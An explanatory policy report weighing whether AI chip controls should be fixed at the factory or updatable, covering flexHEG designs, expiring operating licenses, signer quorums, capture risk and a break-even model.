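# Should AI chip controls be fixed at the factory or updatable? The argument from capture risk

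## What the dispute is about and how AI chip controls work

An AI chip control is a technical limit or check on the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models. It lets someone other than the owner, usually a government, see or restrict how the owner uses the chip. The dispute is over whether a control's rules should be fixed at the factory or open to change later.

One camp wants governments to be able to change the rules on AI chips after sale, through signed software updates, because nobody knows yet what a future AI treaty will need to limit. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the best-known design, called for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". The other camp worries that whoever can change the rules could use that power against domestic rivals. If that danger is serious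 enough, it might be better to build chips that nobody can alter, even though their rules will become outdated.

Few people have explicitly defended chips whose controls can't be changed, and neither critic discussed here argues for them. Most critics object to something broader. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the blogger thedavidsj, argues that a regime controlling the world's computing power could let rulers lock in their position permanently, though it accepts some export controls and customer checks. NVIDIA, the leading chip designer, rejects any built-in means of disabling a chip without its user's consent in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, under a heading that condemns "hard-coded" controls.

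A fixed-function control is a limit or check that the manufacturer sets when making the chip and that nobody can change afterwards. An updatable control has rules that holders of authorized cryptographic keys can change after sale by signing an update.

### Why governments look to chips

AI chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. NVIDIA's H100, a common reference point, has 80 billion transistors and costs about $40,000, and developers of the most advanced models link more than 100,000 chips of this class to train one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule can target them without affecting phones and laptops. The supply chain is also narrow, with NVIDIA dominating design,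 the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominating manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML making critical machinery.

Computing power is much easier to police than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Big training runs draw a lot of electricity in a physical place, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (FLOP, for floating-point operations) gives a rough idea of how capable it is. For that last reason, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

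Under existing export controls, regulators lose track of a chip once it ships. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggling case in which the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then sent them on to China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, favors research into controls on the chip itself, which would go wherever the chip goes.

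AI chips are used for far more than training dangerous models. As thedavidsj points out, a government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity it generates, whereas AI chips are themselves general-purpose. A system for controlling them therefore affects a great deal of ordinary commercial, scientific and political activity, which makes the system worth capturing.

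### Inside an updatable chip

The most developed updatable design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed casing with a second, much smaller processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can observe the data and instructions that go in and out. It can sign statements about what the chip has done and, optionally, enforce a ruleset that determines which computations the chip will run.

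To apply a limit on the size of a training run, for example, each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs and attaches the count to any data it sends on. Simply adding these counts together can count the same work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and returns the work marked as 3,000, the first chip would report 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it added that figure to its own tally. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) avoids this by having every processor keep a separate count for each contributing chip and pass the whole log along. At the end, the system can certify that a model took less than some number of operations without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about how the developer built it. With enforcement switched on, the guarantee processor can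 also use the count to block the operation that would cross the limit.

These controls need a secure enclosure, because otherwise the owner could open the casing and cut a wire. If the chip only has to report, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can see. If the chip has to enforce a rule against the owner's will, the enclosure must respond to an intrusion by itself, wiping the secret keys and perhaps blowing microscopic fuses so that the chip never works again. The designers keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including a government, can trigger it remotely as a weapon.

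The rules are stored in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's own components. Many devices already limit which firmware they will load, and a feature called Secure Boot does this with digital signatures. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret, and the chip holds the matching public key. To release an update, the manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the private key. The chip recomputes the fingerprint and uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has changed the code or signed it with the wrong key, the check fails and the chip rejects the update. A related feature, rollback protection, stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with looser rules.

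FlexHEG uses this arrangement but changes who holds the private keys, here called update keys. The chip could require signatures from several states before accepting a change. However many signatures it requires, the chip can check only whether they are valid, so it would load a rule that serves a faction just as it would load a safety rule, provided the right keys had signed it.

Much of this is still only proposed. Ansari says on-chip counting of operations, including the flexHEG version, still needs research and lacks working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for advanced AI. That makes roughly four to eight years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Cruder controls could come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export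 Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware-based licensing scheme could be ready within a year for chips that already have Secure Boot-style checks, rollback protection and secure memory, as the H100 appears to.

### Why an off-switch works by expiry

A chip's owner controls every cable and antenna that leads to it, so an unwilling owner can block a remote message telling the chip to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out. The chip needs an operating license, a signed authorization that expires, and without a new one it stops or loses functions. An owner who blocks messages therefore also blocks the renewals that keep the chip fully working.

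James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, worked out a version in detail in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). In his design, thousands of tiny security blocks sit throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but necessary function such as routing data. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number, which the owner forwards to the licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that number and sends it back, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses up a little of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working. The random number prevents an owner from saving one valid license and reusing it forever.

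The chip needs no internet connection for any of this, since a courier could carry the numbers and licenses on a storage device, but it does need an authority that keeps issuing licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports such licensing, calls it a "controllable pause button" for chips already in use.

Shorter licenses give the authority more control over the chips. If a license runs for three months, an owner can keep using the chips for up to three months after the authority turns hostile. With daily licenses the authority can act almost at once, but a broken communications link could also halt a data center that has broken no rules. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days partly for that reason. Because the chips turn off without a valid license, they would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, so Petrie wants encrypted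 backups in several places.

Expiry is also the way to force an update on an owner who dislikes a new rule and would otherwise not install it. Petrie and Aarne propose a license that names a minimum firmware version, so that a chip running older rules stops. An updatable control that can bind unwilling owners therefore contains an off-switch, or at least a throttle. Designers can limit it to a throttle by letting an expired chip fall back on a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of computations that it always allows.

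### Capture, and three questions people run together

Capture means that a person or faction gains the power to set chip rules and uses it for its own ends, especially against domestic rivals. Suppose a country requires every large data center to renew its chips' licenses each month with a ministry. An opposition party and two friendly newspapers rent their computing power from the same firm. Six weeks before an election, the ministry stops answering that firm's renewal requests, without issuing an order or seizing equipment. The firm's chips stop working when their licenses run out, while every other data center in the country keeps running.

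The designers recognize this problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that a license specific to each device, issued by the home government, would give that government "substantially more power over individual users", and that it could abuse this power. But the invented ministry used an off-switch against one customer, which would not have required the power to change the rules. Arguments about capture often confuse the power to switch chips off, the power to target one customer and the power to change the rules, so it helps to consider them separately.

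The dispute is about whether anyone should be able to change a chip's controls after it is sold. CNAS describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would keep a buyer from assembling a cluster big enough to train an advanced model. The manufacturer could set that number permanently or leave it updatable, and the limit would work the same way on the day of sale. CNAS prefers parameters "updateable by the exporter", so that a whole generation of hardware is not bound by one guess about AI development.

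Some AI chip controls can stop a chip, while others only report on it. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defense bill, is about reporting. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require some way to verify where exported chips are, with location signals as the strictest option. To check a chip's location, a server sends it a signal and times the reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic on-site audits would be enough to satisfy the version that a House committee passed in March. If a check shows that a chip has moved, the government still has to send someone after it.

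Controls differ in how easily they can be used against a single owner. A ruleset that applies to every chip is hard to aim at a particular rival, though perhaps not as hard as it looks. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group of states with enough votes could write a general rule that throttles a type of chip or model used mostly by one country, and a government with sole control could presumably try the same on a domestic firm with unusual equipment. Device-by-device licensing can target one owner directly. Location locks fall in between, because the authority running the reference servers chooses which places are allowed, and if the signals also identify the chip, it can ignore one owner's requests.

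| Control | Can anyone change the rule after sale? | Can it stop the chip? | Can it single out one owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-set cap on cluster size | No | Only for clusters above the cap | No |
| License check with a hardwired key | No | Yes | Yes |
| FlexHEG that only verifies, with voluntary updates | Yes | No | No |
| FlexHEG enforcing one ruleset for all | Yes | Yes | Only through a rule shaped to fit that owner |
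| FlexHEG with a license for each device | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows don't fit the usual picture. Petrie's security blocks have the authority's public key wired into the circuit, so no update can replace the key or remove the check. The control is therefore fixed-function by the definition above, but it is also an off-switch. Whoever holds the matching private key can shut off a single customer by doing nothing, so fixing the design at the factory would not have protected the firm in the invented case.

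The reverse example is a verification-only flexHEG, which can prove how the owner used the chip but cannot block any use. Its firmware can change any number of times. Petrie and Aarne explain that updates can be voluntary because each certificate states which version of the checks produced it, so a treaty partner who wants the newer version can reject certificates from the older one. An owner who ignores the update, or refuses to prove anything, still has a working chip. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this design gives governments no new direct power to restrict anyone. That holds as long as installation stays voluntary. If the guarantee processor can physically block the AI chip but runs firmware that never does so, a government with the update keys could sign a version that does, then pass a law ordering owners to install it.

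## The arguments for each side as a decision under uncertainty

People who want updatable controls point out that chips take years to design and replace, so a manufacturer that fixes a rule at the factory has to guess what AI will be like several years ahead. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, an early account of flexHEG, call this a perennial problem in governing technology. They leave open which rules the chips should enforce, because their design lets governments choose the rules later and change them.

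### Why the designers want rules that can change

A cap on the size of a training run is probably the simplest rule to put on a chip, but it could easily turn out to be the wrong one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that researchers may find some model architectures much less risky than others, in which case a good rule would treat them differently. Governments might also want chips to require a test for dangerous abilities partway through training. A chip with only a hardwired cap could not enforce either rule.

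Developers will also look for ways around the rules. For example, they could build a mixture of experts, a system of several neural networks that each handle certain kinds of input. The networks exchange little data, so a guarantee processor monitoring one of them can't easily detect that it is part of a larger system. A developer could keep every network under the cap while the whole system exceeds it. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected people to discover more tricks like this, and they saw governments' ability to rewrite the rules in response as an advantage of flexHEG.

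Updatable chips could also spare governments a new treaty for each new problem. States would negotiate once over who may sign rule changes, and each later change would need only those signatures. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to understand each risk properly only once it begins to appear, so they see great value in having a framework in place by then. States that disagree about a new rule would still have to bargain before signing, but they would skip the years it takes to design new chips and replace the old ones.

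Patches would matter even if no government ever changed its policy. The guarantee processor has deep access to the AI chip, which makes it a tempting target for hackers, and Petrie and colleagues rely partly on firmware updates to repair flaws found after sale. The baseline ruleset in their flexHEG design shows how awkward an unchangeable rule can be. Authorities could not easily force owners to accept a new version, so Petrie and colleagues admit that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the ruleset.

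A chip that accepts security patches will also accept political rules from the same keyholders unless something on the chip limits what updates may contain. Petrie and colleagues think such limits are probably infeasible in early versions, and they concede that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". For people who mainly want a chip that never forces its owner to report to anyone, they recommend verification with no forced updates. So even the main advocates of updatable chips have doubts about the version that gives the rule-setters the most power.

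### What the critics object to

thedavidsj objects to the way AI safety advocates often frame the choice, as a large risk of catastrophe on one side and a harmless delay on the other. Whether the delay is harmless depends on how governments bring it about. Anyone running a strict regime over the world's computing power would be powerful twice over, because the controls would have to be severe and because the resource matters so much. If they used that power to lock in their rule, thedavidsj thinks the resulting future "could plausibly be worse than no future at all". The post gives no probabilities, but its author believes this danger is likely to be significantly greater than the one the controls would prevent, particularly while democracies are weakening.

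Supporters of strict controls often reply that the world already controls uranium without becoming a dictatorship. thedavidsj answers that large quantities of non-depleted uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can stop at the power station and don't have to check how the electricity is used. With AI chips, the general-purpose activity happens on the chip itself, so inspectors have to look at what a chip is doing to know whether its use is dangerous. thedavidsj, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the excessively risky uses and leave nearly everyone else's private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

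The argument from thedavidsj is strong against rules about use but fairly weak against a very high cap on the operations in one training run. A hospital running a diagnostic model on ten chips would never come near such a cap, and the chips would need to certify only that the total stayed below the limit, which is a lot like weighing uranium. Misuse, however, depends on purpose. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip searching a computer system for security flaws can't know whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. The post is about how severe controls are and never discusses whether they can change. But the holders of the update keys could turn a cap on training into a rule about use, which nobody could do to a cap wired into the chip.

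Scott Alexander prefers a comparison with prescription drugs. He worked on Plan A, a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on July 9. The plan would have the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander notes that American makers of Xanax and the pharmacies that buy it have to register with the government and accept inspections. He says the system annoys doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and nobody calls it a dictatorship. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden.

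The comparison works for registration and inspection. But Plan A also includes chips that let either country halt a data center's work at any time, whereas no one can remotely disable Xanax after a pharmacy has sold it.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, technology policy researcher Jai Vipra worries that chip controls, once accepted, will be subject to function creep, the spread of a law or technology beyond its original purpose. For example, police forces may adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects governments to likewise use chip controls against any computing they find inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with the state's favorites.

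The police in that example repurposed their cameras without rebuilding them, by searching for different people. The uses of an operating license can expand in the same way even if nobody can alter the chip, because an official can start refusing renewals for new reasons. If the rules are updatable, the authority can also change what the chip checks for. A fixed limit on cluster size prevents both kinds of change.

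Vipra adds that function creep could outlast the benefits of the controls. Strict American controls give China and others a reason to develop their own chips, and once they succeed, the controls no longer restrain them. The governments that imposed the controls would still have the power to watch and restrict their own citizens and companies.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, is more concerned with trade and foreign trust. His *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* responds to two reports, one from CNAS and one from the research organization RAND. RAND's "offline licensing" is a form of operating license. If an Indian company bought 10,000 chips and passed them to the Chinese military, the licensor could stop renewing the license and the chips would become useless. Castro objects that every other customer, at home or abroad,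 would know that Washington could do this to them. He points out that American officials already worry about China remotely disabling cars and port cranes in the United States.

RAND's other idea, the "fixed set", would let a chip exchange data only with an approved group of chips, or only up to some limit. Castro calls it much narrower and significantly less controversial. This is about as close as any of these critics comes to favoring a fixed-function control, but it still falls well short. "Fixed" refers to the group of chips, and a manufacturer could still make the limit updatable, as CNAS would like. Castro also ends by rejecting on-chip governance measures in general.

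Vipra opposes every kind of hardware control, including those that only report. Castro rejects off-switches, as NVIDIA does, but finds some controls worse than others. thedavidsj objects more strongly to more severe controls. Neither Vipra nor Castro proposes a chip with permanent limits as the solution.

Objections to off-switches can lead people to favor more adjustable chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic, partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and that a permanent performance limit is useless for an owner who should be able to run advanced models. It proposes a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when necessary, which means somebody has to decide when to slow it.

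### Whether governments would do something cruder anyway

In their 2024 work on flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues respond to worries about abuse by arguing that if governments come to see AI as being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they will control it somehow, with or without special chips. For example, a government could allow only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips, then order those providers to monitor and control their customers. A chip that checks a rule locally and reports almost nothing might protect privacy better than that.

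Governments do seem willing to use crude methods that don't need an off-switch on the chip. Alexander lists rules that the Trump administration introduced in January 2026 as part of its policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers have to investigate their customers and their customers' customers, certify how well those customers guard the chips, and send the chips to an outside laboratory for testing. In June 2026, ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about technology policy, discussed a sudden US export control that had made Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, unavailable. According to Alexander, the government allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

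Governments could use the crude methods alongside chip controls, which would give an abusive government two tools. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, recommends both. Governments would limit direct sales to small buyers and steer those buyers toward cloud services, and new chips would have to prove their location to function.

The reply also assumes that the government is already alarmed, but Petrie and colleagues describe a scenario in which the hardware comes first. Companies would add parts of it to protect their models from theft, and export rules might then require it in foreign data centers. Major governments would adopt it for an international agreement only later, perhaps after a serious accident. If that accident never happened, the hardware would still be in place, and a government that would never have bothered to build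 a cloud licensing system could inherit a much more convenient one.

How easily a control can be abused matters a great deal. A president might want to cut a hostile television network off from AI. Under a cloud licensing law, officials would have to send an order to each provider the network uses. The providers' lawyers would read the order and their engineers would carry it out, and any of them could leak it or challenge it in court. If each device needed a license, one office could cut the network off by not renewing its licenses. If neither system existed, the president would have to create one. On Petrie and Aarne's timeline, building and spreading a full flexHEG system would take at least as long as a US presidential term, so opponents would have at least one election in which to stop it.

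The delay protects less against someone willing to use a cruder tool, such as the firmware licensing that might be ready within a year on some existing chips. The Fable case also suggests that a government can use its existing powers quickly against one well-known company, though that action was public and the company could negotiate. The reply about crude oversight seems to reduce the harm that updatable chips would add, but not to zero.

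### The limit to data-center chips

Another common answer is that the controls would not apply to ordinary people's devices. Aarne and Petrie want enforcement only on specialized AI chips, and the 2024 report argued that this would make the controls of little use against ordinary political activity.

The technical half of this answer is sound. Alexander reports that the largest training run across scattered locations has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the most advanced models, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one such model would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could therefore exempt laptops from the controls and lose very little.

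The exemption might not last, however. Plan A says that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to cap it or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. On current growth, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a license for a laptop, but Plan A already foresees extending the control it proposes. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that AI chips are "omni-use" because they are somewhat optimized versions of ordinary consumer chips, which would make the boundary between the two hard to maintain.

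The political half of the answer is weaker. A campaign's phones and laptops would be free of controls, but the AI that translates its leaflets and analyzes its polling probably runs in a data center. Alexander argues that people already accept a lot of monitoring. His example is OpenAI, which disclosed after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 that it had banned the killer's account months earlier, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The case also shows that whoever controls data centers can reach people who have never owned an AI chip.

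### A break-even model

This report uses a small model to illustrate how much depends on each of these disagreements. Neither the model nor its numbers come from the writers above.

If the chance that someone captures the power to set chip rules is *h* each year, the chance of at least one capture over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. A 1% yearly chance becomes 9.6% over ten years, and a 3% yearly chance becomes 26%.

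Let *L* be the added harm from a capture, meaning the harm a captor can do with updatable chips beyond what the same person could do with fixed ones. Let *B* be the benefit of changing the rules well when they need changing. Fixed controls are the better choice if

chance of capture × *L* > chance that rules need changing × chance that authorities change them well × *B*

If both probabilities on the right side are one half, that side equals a quarter of *B*. Over ten years, with a 1% yearly chance of capture, fixed controls are better only if *L* is more than 2.6 times *B*. With a 3% yearly chance, they are better if *L* is more than 0.95 times *B*. The table gives the break-even value of *L* as a multiple of *B* over the same period.

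| Yearly chance of capture | Chance over ten years | Rules need changing 50%, changed well 50% | Rules need changing 90%, changed well 50% | Rules need changing 90%, changed well 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 25 | 45 | 18 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 3% | 26% | 0.95 | 1.7 | 0.69 |

The yearly chance of capture makes the biggest difference, and it is very hard to estimate. The last column matters too, because even if the rules are almost certain to go out of date, updatable chips aren't worth much if the authorities rarely update them well.

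*L* covers only the harm that the update power adds, so it need not be enormous even though a permanent dictatorship might be as bad as extinction. Suppose that permanent dictatorship and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, and score each at 100. If the update power raises the chance that a captor's rule becomes permanent by ten percentage points, *L* is 10. If a good rule change lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by five points, *B* is 5. *L* is then twice *B*, so on the table's first set of assumptions updatable chips are better than fixed ones at a 1% yearly chance of capture and worse at 3%. *L* would be smaller if the captor could do nearly as much damage through cloud providers.

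The kind of control also affects *L*. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), compiled by Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a response from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin thinks people overlook how much pause buttons differ. Plan A would let one of a few powers halt computing everywhere, which he finds much less dangerous than letting a power shut out people it dislikes while exempting itself. A captor gains little from a button that also stops the captor's own data centers.

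Much of the public argument is about *B*. Ramez Naam, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism", but says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid AI progress and a risk of losing control. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence fairly soon, agrees that a plan this disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Buterin says he doesn't know which world he is living in, and suggests that the two sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement. A further difficulty for chips is that the hardware would have to be in place before the trigger, so the danger of capture would also exist before then.

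The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the harm from a botched rule change. If that harm were a fifth of the gain from a good change, the break-even values in the third column would fall from 2.6 to 2.1 and from 0.95 to 0.76. The model also leaves out the value of security patches, which favors updatable chips even if the rules never change.

It also assumes that the chance of capture does not depend on the design or on the need for new rules. The power to control a country's computing might attract people who want to abuse it, which would raise *h* for updatable chips in particular. An emergency that calls for new rules is also a good time to seize control of them.

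The model also doesn't account for new chips. A manufacturer can build a better fixed rule into the next generation, so correcting a fixed rule means waiting a few years for the old chips to stop mattering. That shrinks *B* if the world can wait that long. Governments could also avoid choosing between fixed and updatable controls, for instance by using chips that only verify and that owners update voluntarily.

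Finally, the model assumes that the controls cover all the computing that matters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that even if every new chip had controls, chips already in use would stay outside any hardware regime for a substantial period. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, but finding a chip would not add a guarantee processor to it. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ones without controls.

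If uncontrolled chips removed 40% of the benefit, the same break-even values would fall to 1.6 and 0.57. Uncontrolled chips might also reduce *L*, because a captor's targets could use them to escape the controls. But they would probably reduce *B* more, because a government that wants to break the rules will try hard to find or make uncontrolled chips, while a newspaper that rents computing from an ordinary cloud company will use whatever chips the company has.

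## How an updatable chip design tries to prevent abuse

The break-even model takes the yearly chance of capture as given, but designers of updatable chips can try to lower it. The flexHEG designers have considered several ways to do so since 2024 and have given up on one of the most important, at least for early versions.

### The original vision

FlexHEG began as an idea of David "davidad" Dalrymple. His short talk *flexHEG* (2025) starts from three standard properties of a secure computer. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can stop you from running a computation. Dalrymple would leave confidentiality and integrity with the chip's owner and give the governing authority control over availability. The authority could block certain computations whatever the owner did, but no future update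 could let it spy on the owner covertly.

The chip would have to work even if the owner cut every outgoing connection. For a location check, for example, satellites could broadcast signed signals, and the owner could feed them in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The authority would have to publish its policies and could have no "secret lever" for shutting down someone's work. Updates might come as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. A quorum of keyholders could change its own membership. An update could also permanently rule out certain kinds of later update, so the keyholders could make promises they could not break.

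In the original vision, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, each chip would also check every rule itself, so no authority would need to know who owned the chip or where it was.

These safeguards protect owners much better against spying than against being cut off. Suppose an authority openly published a rule that chips may not run a translation model for a minority language. The rule would meet the requirements on privacy and disclosure, because the authority would have no secret control and would see nobody's data. Only an earlier, permanent limit on later updates could stop it. The power at stake is also large. One of Dalrymple's examples is a worldwide limit of 50,000 tradable tokens, like taxi medallions, for running advanced AI agents.

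The changeable quorum carries its own risk. Dalrymple wants one or a few governments to be able to start the system and add others later without making new chips. Until others are added, whoever starts it has full control, and nothing on the chip forces them to share it.

### Who signs an update

In Petrie and Aarne's code for the signature check, the chip counts the valid signatures that came with the new firmware, ignoring repeat signers and anyone not on its list of *n* signers. It accepts the update once it has counted *k* signatures. Designers could require a supermajority for a new version of the whole system and a smaller majority for changing one number within a set range. An update could also replace the list of signers or change *k*.

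The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed this kind of quorum to protect against government overreach. By 2025, Aarne and Petrie preferred unanimity. In their basic configuration, the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, are stored in the guarantee processor during assembly. The chip accepts a rule change only if every approver has signed it.

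Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity mainly because they doubt that major states would accept anything less. If 7 of 10 votes can pass a rule, a state needs 4 votes to block one alone. (Their formula, *n* − *k*, gives 3, which is one too few.) A state with fewer votes could face rules written against it, perhaps to make it share its AI technology. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to bargain for enough votes to block rules alone, which would have the same effect as requiring its approval. They do see one advantage in majority voting, which would let the other states restrain one that was gathering too much power.

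Requiring unanimity lets the approver least worried about AI risk decide how strict the rules can be, and each extra approver makes agreement slower. In the break-even model, unanimity should lower both the chance of capture and the chance that authorities change the rules well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the yearly chance of capture from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of a good change from 50% to 20%. If the rules are 90% likely to need changing, fixed chips would be better only if the added harm from a capture exceeded 18 times the benefit of a good change, up from 4.7 times. Unanimity would therefore be well worth requiring if it really made capture ten times less likely.

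The signatures mean little if someone has hidden an extra key or a backdoor in the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the parts together and justify each choice to one another. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. The blocs could also build separate enclosures, one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie hope this duplication would raise the cost of security only from something like 5% of the chip's price to 10%. They would not let one bloc build the only guarantee processor for its rival's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the builder restrict those chips.

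Inspectors would also take about one in every 1,000 finished devices for extensive testing. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be under 10%, so sampling protects much better against large-scale tampering than against a backdoor aimed at a few buyers.

### Three approvers and an expiring rule

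Each update in Aarne and Petrie's configuration expires after a set period, for example three months, which a clock inside the device tracks. The first versions might last only a month so that owners install fixes quickly. When an update expires, the chip locks unless it has a baseline ruleset to fall back on. Without expiry, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter rule and then keep using the old one.

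Expiry is dangerous when every approver must sign each update. If the approvers can't agree on the next one, every chip in the system locks on the same day. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips could cause this deliberately by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the current version, but it is difficult to decide how many signatures an extension should need.

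Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and one signature is enough. The current rules expire on March 31, and earlier that month all three approvers sign a stricter set. A also secretly signs a three-month extension of the old rules and keeps one of its data centers on them. The extension is valid, and nothing on those chips would reveal that a newer version exists. A can train models there under the old rules until the end of June, and then sign another extension.

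If an extension needs two signatures, A can't do this alone. But B and C can refuse to sign either an extension of the old rules or new rules until A gives them what they want, and A can't keep its chips running without one of them. B's and C's chips would lock too, so the threat is most believable if they depend less on AI chips than A does or know a way around the lock. B and C could also secretly extend the old rules for themselves while A follows the new ones. If an extension needs all three signatures, any one approver can lock everyone's chips.

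| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to secretly keep the old rules | Approvers needed to lock all the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If an extension needs signatures from *m* of *n* approvers, *m* approvers can cheat by working together, and *n* − *m* + 1 can lock the chips by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so changing *m* makes one abuse harder and the other easier. Only adding approvers can make both harder, but it also slows agreement on new rules.

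Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips with rollback protection could prove remotely which firmware version they are running. But a government could evade this check by reporting some chips lost in transit and running them in a secret data center. They also suggest locking each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature and never issue two with conflicting lifetimes, though they leave the details to future research. Any spare copy of the key would defeat this scheme, and a government would want backups. They note that proving someone did not sign an update would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

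Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that any approver can halt the industry. Advanced AI might affect everyone, so perhaps its development should require the consent of every major power. They think this would work better if a lockdown stopped only the chips used for AI research, while chips that run finished models fell back on the baseline ruleset.

### Whether a quorum of states protects citizens

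These procedures mainly protect the approvers from one another. Citizens have no key, so they are protected only when a foreign government refuses to sign something their own government wants.

Requiring several governments to sign each rule would sometimes help a lot. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and an American president wants a rule that would block AI models used mainly by the opposition. China and the EU would have little reason to help the president, and the rule would apply to their own chips too unless its wording exempted them. The text of the rule would also be public if the authorities followed Dalrymple's requirement.

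The protection is much weaker when all the governments want the same thing. For example, they might all favor a rule requiring every chip to have a license from the government of the country it is in. Each could sincerely say that the rule would help catch smugglers, and each would gain power at home. Once they had all signed, any of them could cut off a domestic opponent without a foreign signature, as the ministry did in the invented election case.

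To make such licenses harder to abuse, Aarne and Petrie propose that a license from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. With three possible issuers, the opposition's cloud provider could apply to the other two governments if its own stopped answering. It would need one of them to agree, and its own government could still send the police, but the ministry could no longer shut down the provider just by staying silent. The drawback is that any issuer could also license smuggled chips, so a government that wants licensing mainly to keep chips away from a rival would probably reject this version.

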